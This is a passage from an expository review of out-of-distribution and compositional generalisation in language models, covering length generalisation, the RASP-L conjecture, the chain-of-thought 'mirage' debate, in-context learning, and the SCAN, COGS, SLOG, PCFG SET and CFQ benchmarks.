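All four boundaries are precisely defined, but each of the three sums is in-distribution under some of them and out-of-distribution under others. Coverage can't settle how to classify the sums either, because it applies only to inputs of a fixed length.

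The choice of condition matters because different splits expose different shortcuts. A model that added each column separately and never carried would get 555 + 444 and 2000 + 3000 right, but would give 990 for 999 + 001. A model that had memorised a table of three-digit sums would get 999 + 001 right but have no entry for 2000 + 3000.

A random split of the three-digit sums makes 999 + 001 in-distribution, but sums like it are rare. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of 100 cases and to exactly 9 in 10 of them. The probability that the units produce a carry and that the tens and hundreds pass it on only because their digits add up to 9 is therefore

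$$0.45\times0.1\times0.1=0.0045.$$

A random training set of 10,000 sums would contain about 45 of them. With ten-digit numbers, about one sum in two billion has such a chain through every column, so a training set of many millions of random sums would probably contain none. Like the legal contract missing from a collection of documents, such a sum is ID only in the sense that the process that generated the training data could have produced it.

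### What counts as a longer input?

Length is a natural feature to split by, since inputs can grow without limit while the rule stays the same. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four of Google's pretrained LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the parity task, the model must determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. In the variable assignment task, it must work out the value of the last variable in a short Python program that sets variables to true or false.

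| Task | Training lengths | Test lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10–21 bits | 3–40 bits |
| Variable assignment | 3–8 operations | 3–19 operations |

Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell rapidly on longer inputs. The largest model did little better than the smallest.

The number of bits was the wrong measure of length for parity. In another test, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in testing. A split by number of bits would treat all these strings as in-distribution, but accuracy was 100% when the number of ones was within the training range and no better than guessing when it was outside. This suggests that the models counted the ones and learned which totals are odd, instead of working through the string and switching between "odd" and "even" each time they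 reached a one. Learning the answer for 20 ones by counting doesn't help with 21.

In the variable assignment task too, the number of operations was a poor guide to the boundary, which depended on the length of the longest chain of dependencies. If each line of a ten-line program sets a separate variable, the last value depends on only one line, but if every line uses the result of the line before, it depends on all ten. The models handled programs with more operations than any in training, provided that the longest chain was no longer than those they had seen.

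Even with the right measure of length, we could not predict how a given model will behave on inputs longer than those in training. Models with the same training data and roughly the same ID loss had very different accuracies on parity strings with unfamiliar numbers of ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Reizinger and colleagues found the same pattern in their language of a's and b's, but the models here were pretrained.

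Anil and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write out intermediate results before answering, but the models still made mistakes on strings longer than those in training, even in the first few steps. The main cause seemed to be that the extra material in a longer input distracted the models from the bit they needed next. Putting a few worked examples with intermediate results into a pretrained model's prompt worked much better, and the results improved with model size.

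One model that used worked examples had roughly the same error rate at every step. Such a model still becomes less accurate on longer problems, because errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per step, it would solve 82% of 20-step problems and 67% of 40-step ones. A fall in accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a boundary, and a sudden rise in the error rate per step is better evidence.

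### Which tasks can a transformer extend?

On some tasks, transformers generalise easily to sequences longer than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to count from one number to another, so that "2, 5" should produce "2, 3, 4, 5". The start and end points ranged from 0 to 155. A model trained on sequences no longer than 50 counted almost perfectly at length 100. When the maximum training length was 60 or more, accuracy was almost perfect up to length 150, the longest tested.

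A single rule works for counting at every length: find the two endpoints, read the latest number, and either add one or stop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn rules that are short when written in RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as often as it likes before producing the next token. They use a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

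1. One transformer, with one setting of its weights, can do the task at every length.
2. RASP-L can express the solution simply.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails elsewhere.

The third condition helps explain the carries. If no training sum involves a carry, then "add each column separately" fits the data and is simpler than real addition. Under the conjecture, we would expect failure on 999 + 001, regardless of its distance from the training set. According to this account, we should ask which simple programs fit the training data and whether they give the same answer on the new input.

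Ordinary addition fails the second condition, as far as anyone knows. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises evidence that transformers can handle new lengths in counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying sequences without repeated items, all of which have RASP-L programs. Transformers struggle with new lengths in addition, parity and copying sequences that may contain repeats, and nobody knows of RASP-L programs for these tasks.

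Addition is difficult partly because we write the leading digit of the answer first. In 999 + 001, that digit depends on a carry from the last column, so the model must work through the whole sum before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on one column and the previous carry. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps so that RASP-L programs could solve addition and parity. They report the first strong length generalisation on these tasks by transformers trained from scratch. Whether a model can solve sums longer than those it trained on may therefore depend on the notation.

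Researchers have also changed the architecture to a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This supplies the loop that RASP-L lacks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports that looped transformers outperform its baselines. Another approach changes the position encodings, which mark where each token stands. For example, the units digits of both numbers and of the answer could share one position label, so that the model can find matching digits in numbers of any length. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* cites earlier work for the claim that strong generalisation in arithmetic required encodings with such built-in structure. That seems too strong, since Zhou and colleagues used ordinary learned encodings and changed the notation instead.

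Apparent exceptions to the RASP-L conjecture are hard to confirm, because failing to find a short program for a task doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn. It accepts that a small transformer might find one by chance, but expects a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations together until one of them starts to reduce the loss. Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict results, and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

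### DataAlchemy

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* uses a test environment called DataAlchemy. Its operations include F1, which shifts every letter thirteen places, F2, which moves the first letter to the end, and F3, which reverses the string. The model reads a string and a list of operations, writes the intermediate result and then gives the answer. The paper trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and then changed the task, the length or the format.

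For the task shifts, it tested models on F1 twice after different kinds of training:

| Operations in training | Label in the paper | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 then F1 | in-distribution | 100% |
| F1 then F2; F2 then F1; F2 then F2 | compositional | 1% |
| F1 then F2 | partially out-of-distribution | 0% |
| F2 then F2 | out-of-distribution | 0% |

New strings caused similar failures. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero both when the test strings used letters absent from training and when they rearranged familiar letters.

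To test length, the paper trained models only on four-letter strings. They got every new four-letter string right and every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model produced the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models also failed when the number of operations changed. The paper fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with two operations. Both reached 100% on such problems, but neither exceeded 0.3% on problems with one or three.

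Format shifts inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. With 5% noise, 32% of the fine-tuned LLaMA model's outputs were fully correct, compared with 10% of the Qwen model's. With 30% noise, both models scored about 1% or below. Some of these edits change more than the format, because deleting a letter from the string also removes information the answer depends on.

The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage when it is pushed beyond training distributions", and that models reproduce patterns from their training data instead of making logical inferences. The errors look like copied patterns. A model trained to apply F1 and then F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU.

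But little in these training sets would have led the models to do anything else. Even in the "compositional" training set, F2 is the only operation that ever follows F1, so a model can ignore the label after F1 and still be right every time. Similarly, training data made up only of four-letter strings contains no evidence that strings can have other lengths. These training sets seem to fail the third condition of the RASP-L conjecture, so the results show what happens when a shortcut fits the training data perfectly. In the same paper, grouping the training text so that its effective length varied improved performance on other string lengths, which supports this reading.

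Whether a test is out-of-distribution also depends on when we count two tasks as the same. Applying F1, which changes the letters, and then F2, which moves them, gives the same answer as applying F2 first, for every string. If tasks count as the same when they always give the same output, a model trained on one order has nothing new to learn about the other. Models trained on one order did give correct final answers on the other, but their intermediate steps followed the order from training. The test was therefore out-of-distribution for the intermediate steps but not for the final answers.

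The paper supports its argument with a bound on the test loss. For a loss between 0 and $B$ and $n$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Strings of four and five letters don't overlap, so $\Delta=1$ and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, which makes it uninformative for these length tests. Sequences of length 50 and length 100 in the counting task don't overlap either, and the model succeeded there.

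### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* makes three objections to the paper. The first is that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about how large models reason. The second is that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning requires choosing between approaches and sometimes abandoning one. The third is that the paper calls the models' reasoning unprincipled without comparing it with human reasoning, which also relies on familiar templates and gets worse outside a person's field.

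The objection about size is much weaker now that the paper includes much larger models and the two fine-tuned pretrained ones, which fail in similar ways. On new combinations of operations, the fine-tuned LLaMA model scored 8.5% and the Qwen model 0.01%. Goedecke's second objection is stronger. None of these puzzles gives a model a reason to try one approach and then switch to another, so they can't test whether models do this well. They can still test whether a model follows instructions in a new order, which most kinds of reasoning also require.

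The most useful comparison comes from a similar puzzle with more varied training data. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on strings of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing or rotating the string. They then tested it on chains of up to nine operations:

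| Training data | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step problems | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3-step problems | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3- and 5-step problems | yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3-step problems | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on about 1,660 three-step problems, the model solved 79% of nine-step problems if it wrote out its steps and only 5% if it didn't. In another test, Liang and colleagues taught one operation only in single-step examples and left it out of the multi-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

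The variety of its training data seems the most likely reason this model succeeded where the DataAlchemy models failed. Five operations can form 125 different three-step chains, so a model can't reliably predict the next operation from the previous one. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the DataAlchemy experiments also included fine-tuned pretrained models. Liang and colleagues also had the model copy out the remaining operations after each step. Without this list and the current input, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68% in the tests that kept one operation out of the longer chains. Confirming that variety explains the difference would require training the same model on both kinds of data.

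Liang and colleagues also explain why writing out steps can help. Suppose each step consists of $k$ tokens. If the model's most likely token is wrong, it has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, which costs at least $\log 2$ in loss. A wrong step therefore has an average loss per token of at least $(\log 2)/k$. The final answer can go wrong only if some step does, so adding up the risks over $T$ steps gives

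$$R_{\text{task}}\le\frac{B_\ell\,k}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ and $B_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one token. The whole problem can be new, but the model will still do well if its loss on every individual step is low enough.

This means asking whether each step, rather than the whole problem, is in-distribution. In a nine-step problem, the first step starts from a list of nine operations, and a model trained on three-step problems has never seen such a list. If its steps were all equally reliable, its 99.3% accuracy on three steps would imply about 98% on nine, but it achieved only 79%. So the longer problems contain harder or less familiar steps, even though each one applies a familiar operation. Liang and colleagues allow for this in a second bound, which adds a term for the shift at each step. That term is the largest difference in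 average loss between the two distributions for any model in the class, so it too depends on the kind of model we consider.

### Learning a new task from the prompt

In the puzzles so far, the operations are given in the question. In-context learning is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out the task from a few examples in the prompt. In this setting, a task is OOD if its rule is outside the set of rules used in training.

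In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer how far a rule shifts a sequence of 20 items. It was perfect on shifts of 1 to 5, which it had seen in training, and scored zero on shifts of 6 to 10. A model trained on shifts of 7 to 9 scored zero on shifts of 1 to 3. When training included only single operations and the test combined them, accuracy fell from 100% to 13%.

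Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that a model can sometimes generalise to a whole space of tasks after training on only part of it. Each task is a rule that multiplies ten numbers by ten fixed weights and adds the results. The weights form a vector of length one, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole and tested them on tasks from all over the sphere, with up to 50 examples in each prompt.

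When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the models did well only inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks that pointed almost directly away from the pole. With random noise in the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°.

Whether this counts as generalising a long way depends on whether we measure the missing region by angle or by surface area. Training up to 120° leaves out a third of the range of angles, and the task opposite the pole is 60° from the nearest training task. But the training region covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, and more than 99% at 135°, so the result looks much less impressive when measured by area. However, models trained up to 45°, on less than 1% of the surface, did somewhat better on distant tasks than they would have by applying the solution to the nearest training task.

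The number of training tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the training region. Models trained on more tasks handled new ones inside the region, but they generalised to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were also widely spread. This may help explain the result of Macfarlane and colleagues, whose model saw only five different shifts, though the tasks in the two studies are too different to compare directly.

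To generalise to the whole sphere, the models also had to depart from the best strategy for their training data. A predictor based on the exact training distribution would give zero probability to every task outside the region. Given examples of such a task, it would at best choose the closest task inside the region. The transformers beat this predictor on distant tasks because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. Models trained on narrow regions came closer to this predictor. With only a few examples in the prompt, they were more accurate on their own region than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting linear rules, which makes no assumptions about where the task lies. This advantage came with lower accuracy on tasks elsewhere.

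## How are compositional benchmarks built from hand-chosen exclusions?

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the two sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Compositional benchmarks test models for systematicity. The designer writes a small language, removes certain combinations from the training data, and tests a model on those combinations.

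The sentence "Mary loves John" is only mildly novel to a learner who has heard many other sentences with "Mary" as the subject, and more novel to one who hasn't. Robert Hadley graded networks by how much novelty of this kind they could handle, and concluded in a 1994 review that none he examined was as systematic as people. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) says that what Hadley called strong systematicity requires, among other things, understanding a word in a grammatical role it has never had before, even inside an embedded clause. A learner that knows "hedgehog" only as the subject of "A hedgehog ate the cake" should therefore understand "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog".

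### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the set of commands on which Andreas later tested GECA. Its grammar is small enough to count every command. There are four verbs: "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". Each verb, and also "turn", can take the direction "left" or "right", with or without "opposite" or "around" in front of the direction. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 phrases with a direction, plus the four verbs on their own. Each of these 34 phrases can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of the 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is

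$$102+2\times102^2=20{,}910.$$

The correct output is a sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and then jump, repeated four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever comes before them, and "after" means that the second part of the command is carried out first. "Jump left after walk twice" therefore becomes WALK WALK LTURN JUMP.

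Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch on several splits of these commands. The accuracies below are the best any of their networks achieved, and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Split | A training command | A held-out command | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | jump opposite right after turn opposite right | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
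| Length | jump around left twice | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own | turn left | turn left twice | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only on its own | jump | jump twice | 1.2% |

The random split is an ordinary in-distribution test, with 80% of the commands in the training set. It is also fairly easy, because most test commands only join two familiar halves in a new way. A network trained on 2% of the commands, or roughly 420, got 54% of the rest right, and one trained on 4% got about 93% right. Even the 2% sample contained every command without "and" or "after" that occurred in the test set, either alone or as half of a longer command.

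The length split puts every command that takes up to 22 actions in the training set and the 3,920 longer ones in the test set. "Jump around left twice" takes 16 actions and "walk opposite right thrice" takes nine, so a command that joins them takes 25 and belongs in the test set. So does "jump around left thrice", which has only four words but takes 24 actions. The networks did poorly on the test set, partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best one to continue until it had produced the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

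The last two splits are closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim. By the same counting as before, the "jump" split, which Andreas also used, keeps 7,706 commands out of the training set, more than a third of the total. The networks failed on almost all of them, but excluding "turn left" commands in the same way did little harm. This seems to be because the action LTURN also occurs in the outputs for "walk left" and many other training commands, so the networks had seen it used in longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurred only in the output for "jump".

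The network succeeded with "turn left" overall, but its errors were odd. In one typical run, all 45 errors involved "turn left" or "turn left thrice" joined to another command. The network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the words doing this.

Accuracy rose gradually as more "jump" commands were added to the training set. With eight longer "jump" commands in training, one network got 38% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the networks can generalise well, but not in the all-or-nothing way of a system that has learned a rule. A small test of English–French translation gave a similar result. After training on "I am daxy", a network could translate only one of eight sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is very daxy". It got all eight right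 for "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

Lake and Baroni point out that a learner could extract the rule that "x twice" means doing x and then doing x again, and that the training and test commands in the "jump" split look quite similar when described by such rules. This is their response to the objection that the split proves nothing because nobody should expect a model to do well when the training and test distributions differ. Under an equivalence relation that groups commands differing only in their verbs, "jump twice" is in the same class as "run twice", and no command in the test set is new. The split is out-of-distribution only under a finer relation that separates the verbs, and the networks' failure shows that they treated the verbs differently.

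*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced milder splits, in which a model must combine familiar words like "jump", "around" and "right" in a new way. According to *Compositionality decomposed*, this follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

### COGS

SCAN's commands cover only a small part of English grammar. COGS uses sentences closer to ordinary English, and the task is to produce their meanings. The sentences come from a grammar with 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Kim and Linzen estimate that the grammar's sentence types cover 70–80% of the sentences in ordinary English.

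A model has to translate each sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what. For "A cat smiled" the formula is

$$\text{cat}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{smile.agent}(x_2,x_1).$$

This describes something, $x_1$, that is a cat and is the agent of a smiling event, $x_2$. The subscripts are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero. An asterisk marks a noun with "the", and the "theme" of an event is the thing it happens to. So when "hedgehog" moves from subject to object, the formula must change as follows:

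- Training: in the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is $x_1$ and the agent, which the formula expresses as eat.agent($x_2$, $x_1$).
- Held out: "The baby liked the hedgehog" becomes \*baby($x_1$); \*hedgehog($x_4$); like.agent($x_2$, $x_1$) AND like.theme($x_2$, $x_4$), in which the hedgehog is $x_4$ and the theme.

The training set has 24,155 examples, most of them sampled at random from the grammar. It also includes some words on their own, with their meanings, and one example for each held-out case that needs one, such as a single sentence with "hedgehog" as subject. The generalisation set contains 1,000 examples of each of 21 cases. Here are five of them, with the accuracy of a small transformer trained from scratch:

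| What changes | Training | Held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb becomes passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% |
| Object becomes subject | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | 87% |
| Subject becomes object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31% |
| Modifier moves to the subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% |
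| Clauses nest more deeply | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% |

The first three cases need lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word takes a new place in a familiar structure. The last two need structural generalisation, because the sentence structure is new. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. Eighteen of the 21 cases are lexical, so a model that filled templates perfectly and failed every structural case would still score 86%.

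Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network. All three scored 96–99% on an in-distribution test set but averaged 16–35% on the generalisation set. Accuracy was at or near zero on all three structural cases. Generalisation accuracy also varied much more than test accuracy between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6–8 percentage points.

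The lexical failures came partly from a lack of examples. When Kim and Linzen gave the models 100 training examples for each new word instead of one, the transformer's average accuracy rose from 35% to 63%. But this change didn't improve accuracy on the structural cases, which don't depend on particular words. A transformer with nearly five times as many parameters did no better on average than the original.

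Deeper nesting also requires a longer formula, with position numbers the model may never have produced. In 90% of the errors on the deeper sentences, the model stopped too early. Only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure but the wrong numbers. Length was probably part of the difficulty, since the few correct answers were all at the smallest unseen depth and had formulas no longer than those in training.

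### SLOG

COGS has only three structural cases, so it gives little idea of which new structures are hard. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds 14, for a total of 17. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls SLOG the current standard test of structural generalisation. The training set also grew, to 32,755 examples, because a new structure can only test recombination if its parts appear in the training data. For example, relative clauses are attached to direct objects in training ("Emma saw the dog that Max held") and to subjects in the test ("The dog that Max saw ran").

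Other cases concern gaps in relative clauses and questions. In "the cat that Liam liked", the cat is the object of "liked" but comes before the verb, leaving what linguists call a gap where the object would normally be. Training includes gaps for subjects and direct objects, and the models must then handle "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where the gap follows "to". A further group combines familiar kinds of question with kinds of verb not used in such questions during training. For example, after training on "What did Emma see?" and "Emma gave a fish to the cat", a model should be able to interpret "What did Emma give to the cat?"

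SLOG also changes the test of nesting. COGS trains on depths 0 to 2 and tests on 3 to 12, so all the test sentences are deeper than the training sentences, and they are generally longer too. SLOG trains on depths 0 to 2 and 4, and tests on 3 and 5 to 12. Length can't explain a failure at depth 3, because the model has already seen sentences with an extra level of nesting. SLOG also adds nesting in the middle of a sentence, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held", where the reader has to match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order.

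Early results were much lower than on COGS. No transformer, even when pretrained on large amounts of text, exceeded 40.6% accuracy. A parser that explicitly builds a sentence's structure reached 70.8%, although it had been almost perfect on COGS. Li and colleagues attribute many of its errors to the new gap constructions, which its built-in structure could not represent.

### PCFG SET

SCAN, COGS and SLOG each measure whether models succeed on new combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* argues that compositionality involves several abilities that a model could have separately, and tests five of them on an artificial language called PCFG SET. The language has ten operations that edit strings of symbols. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "repeat" writes the string twice, and "append" joins two strings, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. The designers matched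 the lengths and depths of the instructions to those of English sentences in a translation corpus.

On an ordinary random split, a recurrent network scored 79%, a convolutional network 85% and a transformer 92%. The five tests then alter the training data or the way of scoring:

| Test | Change to the training data | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | four pairs of neighbouring instructions never occur | 53% | 56% | 72% |
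| Productivity | no input has more than eight instructions | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | four instructions get synonyms, which occur only in very short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | none | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | a few examples break the rules | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The first two rows give accuracy on held-out inputs. The systematicity test excludes pairs such as "append swap" from training, though both instructions occur there in other combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* suggests that the models may have learned some pairs of instructions as single units. Learning pairs this way works on a random split, where every pair has occurred in training, but fails when a pair is missing from training.

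The productivity test uses inputs with nine or more instructions. Longer inputs are harder anyway, so the results need to be compared with those of models that trained on some long inputs. The transformer did worse without long inputs in training, even on inputs with the same number of instructions. The other two models did about equally badly with or without them, which suggests that their low scores reflect the difficulty of long inputs more than their absence from training.

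For substitutivity and localism, the figures measure how often a model gives the same answer to two inputs that should be equivalent, whether or not the answer is correct. The localism test compares the model's answer to a whole input with its answer when it has to work in stages. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the researchers first give the model "prepend B , A", then replace that part of the input with the model's answer, A B, and continue until no operations are left. A system that builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts should reach C A B B both ways.

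Many models gave different answers when they worked in stages, because training strings never had more than five symbols and working in stages often produces longer ones. A model might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" and then fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer, because it has never reversed six symbols. The localism score therefore partly measures generalisation to longer strings.

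The overgeneralisation test deliberately includes training examples with wrong answers. "Reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but the training data give A B C C. The percentages are the highest share of these exceptions that a model answered by the general rule at any point in training. A high figure suggests that the model had learned the rule, much as a child who says "goed" has learned how English usually forms the past tense. When exceptions were five times as common, the models hardly overgeneralised. Because the exceptions are in the training set, the test has no held-out inputs and provides evidence about how a model learns rather than a measure of out-of-distribution generalisation.

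### What the designer decides

In each of these benchmarks, somebody chooses the grammar, the units that count as familiar and the combinations to exclude. All three choices affect what a score means.

The grammar determines which generalisations are correct. In English, "Jane shipped the cake to John" can become "Jane shipped John the cake", but "Emma donated the book to the museum" can't become "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS includes only verbs that allow the change. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that they test whether models extend patterns but not whether models restrict them to the right verbs. A model that applied every pattern to every verb would not be penalised, although it would often be wrong about real English.

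The choice of familiar units is less obvious. "Jump" and "turn left" are equally familiar as inputs in SCAN, since each occurs only on its own, but the action for "turn left" is far more familiar as an output. In COGS, a word counts as familiar after one training example, but the transformer scored higher with 100, which shows how much the results depend on that threshold. In PCFG SET, each instruction counts as a unit, but the models may have divided the input differently.

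An exclusion can also remove more than its designer intended. The COGS training data never attaches modifiers such as "on the plate" to subjects, which in English also keeps them away from the beginning of the sentence. A model could therefore fail on "The cake on the table burned" because it had never seen a modifier so early, even if it could handle the structure. Li and colleagues addressed this by adding phrases like "the cat on the table" to the training data as complete examples. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental features of the logical forms that models must output also strongly affect COGS scores, and SLOG counts a formula as correct if it differs from the expected one only in the order of its parts or the names of its variables.

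Choosing exclusions by hand lets us know what a model has failed to do. Kim and Linzen contrast this approach with CFQ, a set of questions whose designers computed the split from the frequencies of elements and their combinations. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, whereas the combinations that COGS tests never occur in its training data.

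### Comparing models with people

These benchmarks rest on the assumption that people would pass them. Lake and Baroni say that someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". They suspect that people would have no trouble with the "jump" split, but they tested no people in that study.

Kim and Linzen cite experiments with children that support some of the lexical cases. Children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a new grammatical role. Children just under three can put an invented verb into the passive after hearing it only in the active. However, the children in that experiment had heard the verb used in eight different ways, while COGS provides one example.

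The evidence is weaker for the structural cases. People can understand three to five levels of nested clauses, so the models' failure at depth 3 is a real difference between them and people. At depth 12, people would presumably get lost too. Kim and Linzen still consider it a fair test, because such sentences are grammatical and a computer doesn't have the limits of human memory. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model has learned the grammar, but then a failure at depth 12 isn't evidence that the model is worse than a person.

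COGS also tests models on subjects with modifiers after training that includes none, which may demand more than children ever have to do. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found only 13 sentences with a modifier on the subject and over 100 with one on the object, so the children did hear some modified subjects. They also heard free-standing phrases like "a disk from a game". Nobody had tested whether people would extend modifiers to subjects after never hearing one there.

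Lake and Baroni's first study also suggested making networks more systematic by training them on many small learning problems governed by similar rules and rewarding them for generalising to new ones. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2023 they presented a method called Meta-Learning for Compositionality. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, summarise the finding as showing that networks optimised specifically for compositional skills achieved human-like systematicity.

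That counts against the view that neural networks are incapable of systematicity, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. Meta-learning also gives the networks practice at working out unfamiliar combinations. Suppose each training problem introduces a few invented words and tests the network on new combinations of them. The test in a new problem of the same kind is then out-of-distribution relative to the examples within that problem, but in-distribution relative to the collection of training problems.

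## How can a training and test split be computed to test composition?

A designer who excludes combinations by hand tests only the combinations they think of. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) compute the split with a method called distribution-based compositionality assessment (DBCA). They call the basic elements of an example atoms and combinations of these elements compounds. DBCA keeps the frequencies of atoms as similar as possible between the training and test sets while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

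They illustrate the idea with four questions:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | Who produced Inception? |
| Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

Each verb, name and question pattern occurs once in each column, but every pairing of a verb with a film is new in the test column. Some compounds still occur in both columns, such as "Who ... Inception?" with any verb in the gap. Even a tiny split can't separate every compound, so the method needs a measure of how much the two sets differ.

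### Atoms and compounds in one question

Keysers and colleagues built the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset for this purpose. It pairs English questions with queries to Freebase, a large public database of facts. The queries are in SPARQL, a formal query language. A program generated each pair by applying rules and recorded every rule it used.

An atom in CFQ is one of these rules. Some rules supply a word, some combine phrases, and others help to turn the meaning into a query. Here is a simplified part of the rule tree for "Who directed [entity]?", in which "[entity]" stands for the name of a film:

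```
question
├── "who"
└── verb phrase
    ├── verb: "directed"
    └── object: [entity]
```

The full version has ten grammar rules, plus the rules that produce the query for every person who directed the film. A compound is a part of this structure that joins several rules. "Directed [entity]" is one compound, and the larger compound "Who directed [entity]?" contains it.

Because compounds are nested, a simple count would include much of the same information twice. If "directed [entity]" only ever occurred inside "Who directed [entity]?", its frequency would add nothing to the frequency of the larger compound. Keysers and colleagues therefore give each compound $G$ a weight. For a compound that occurs once in an example, the weight is

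$$w(G)=1-\max_{G'}P(G'\mid G),$$

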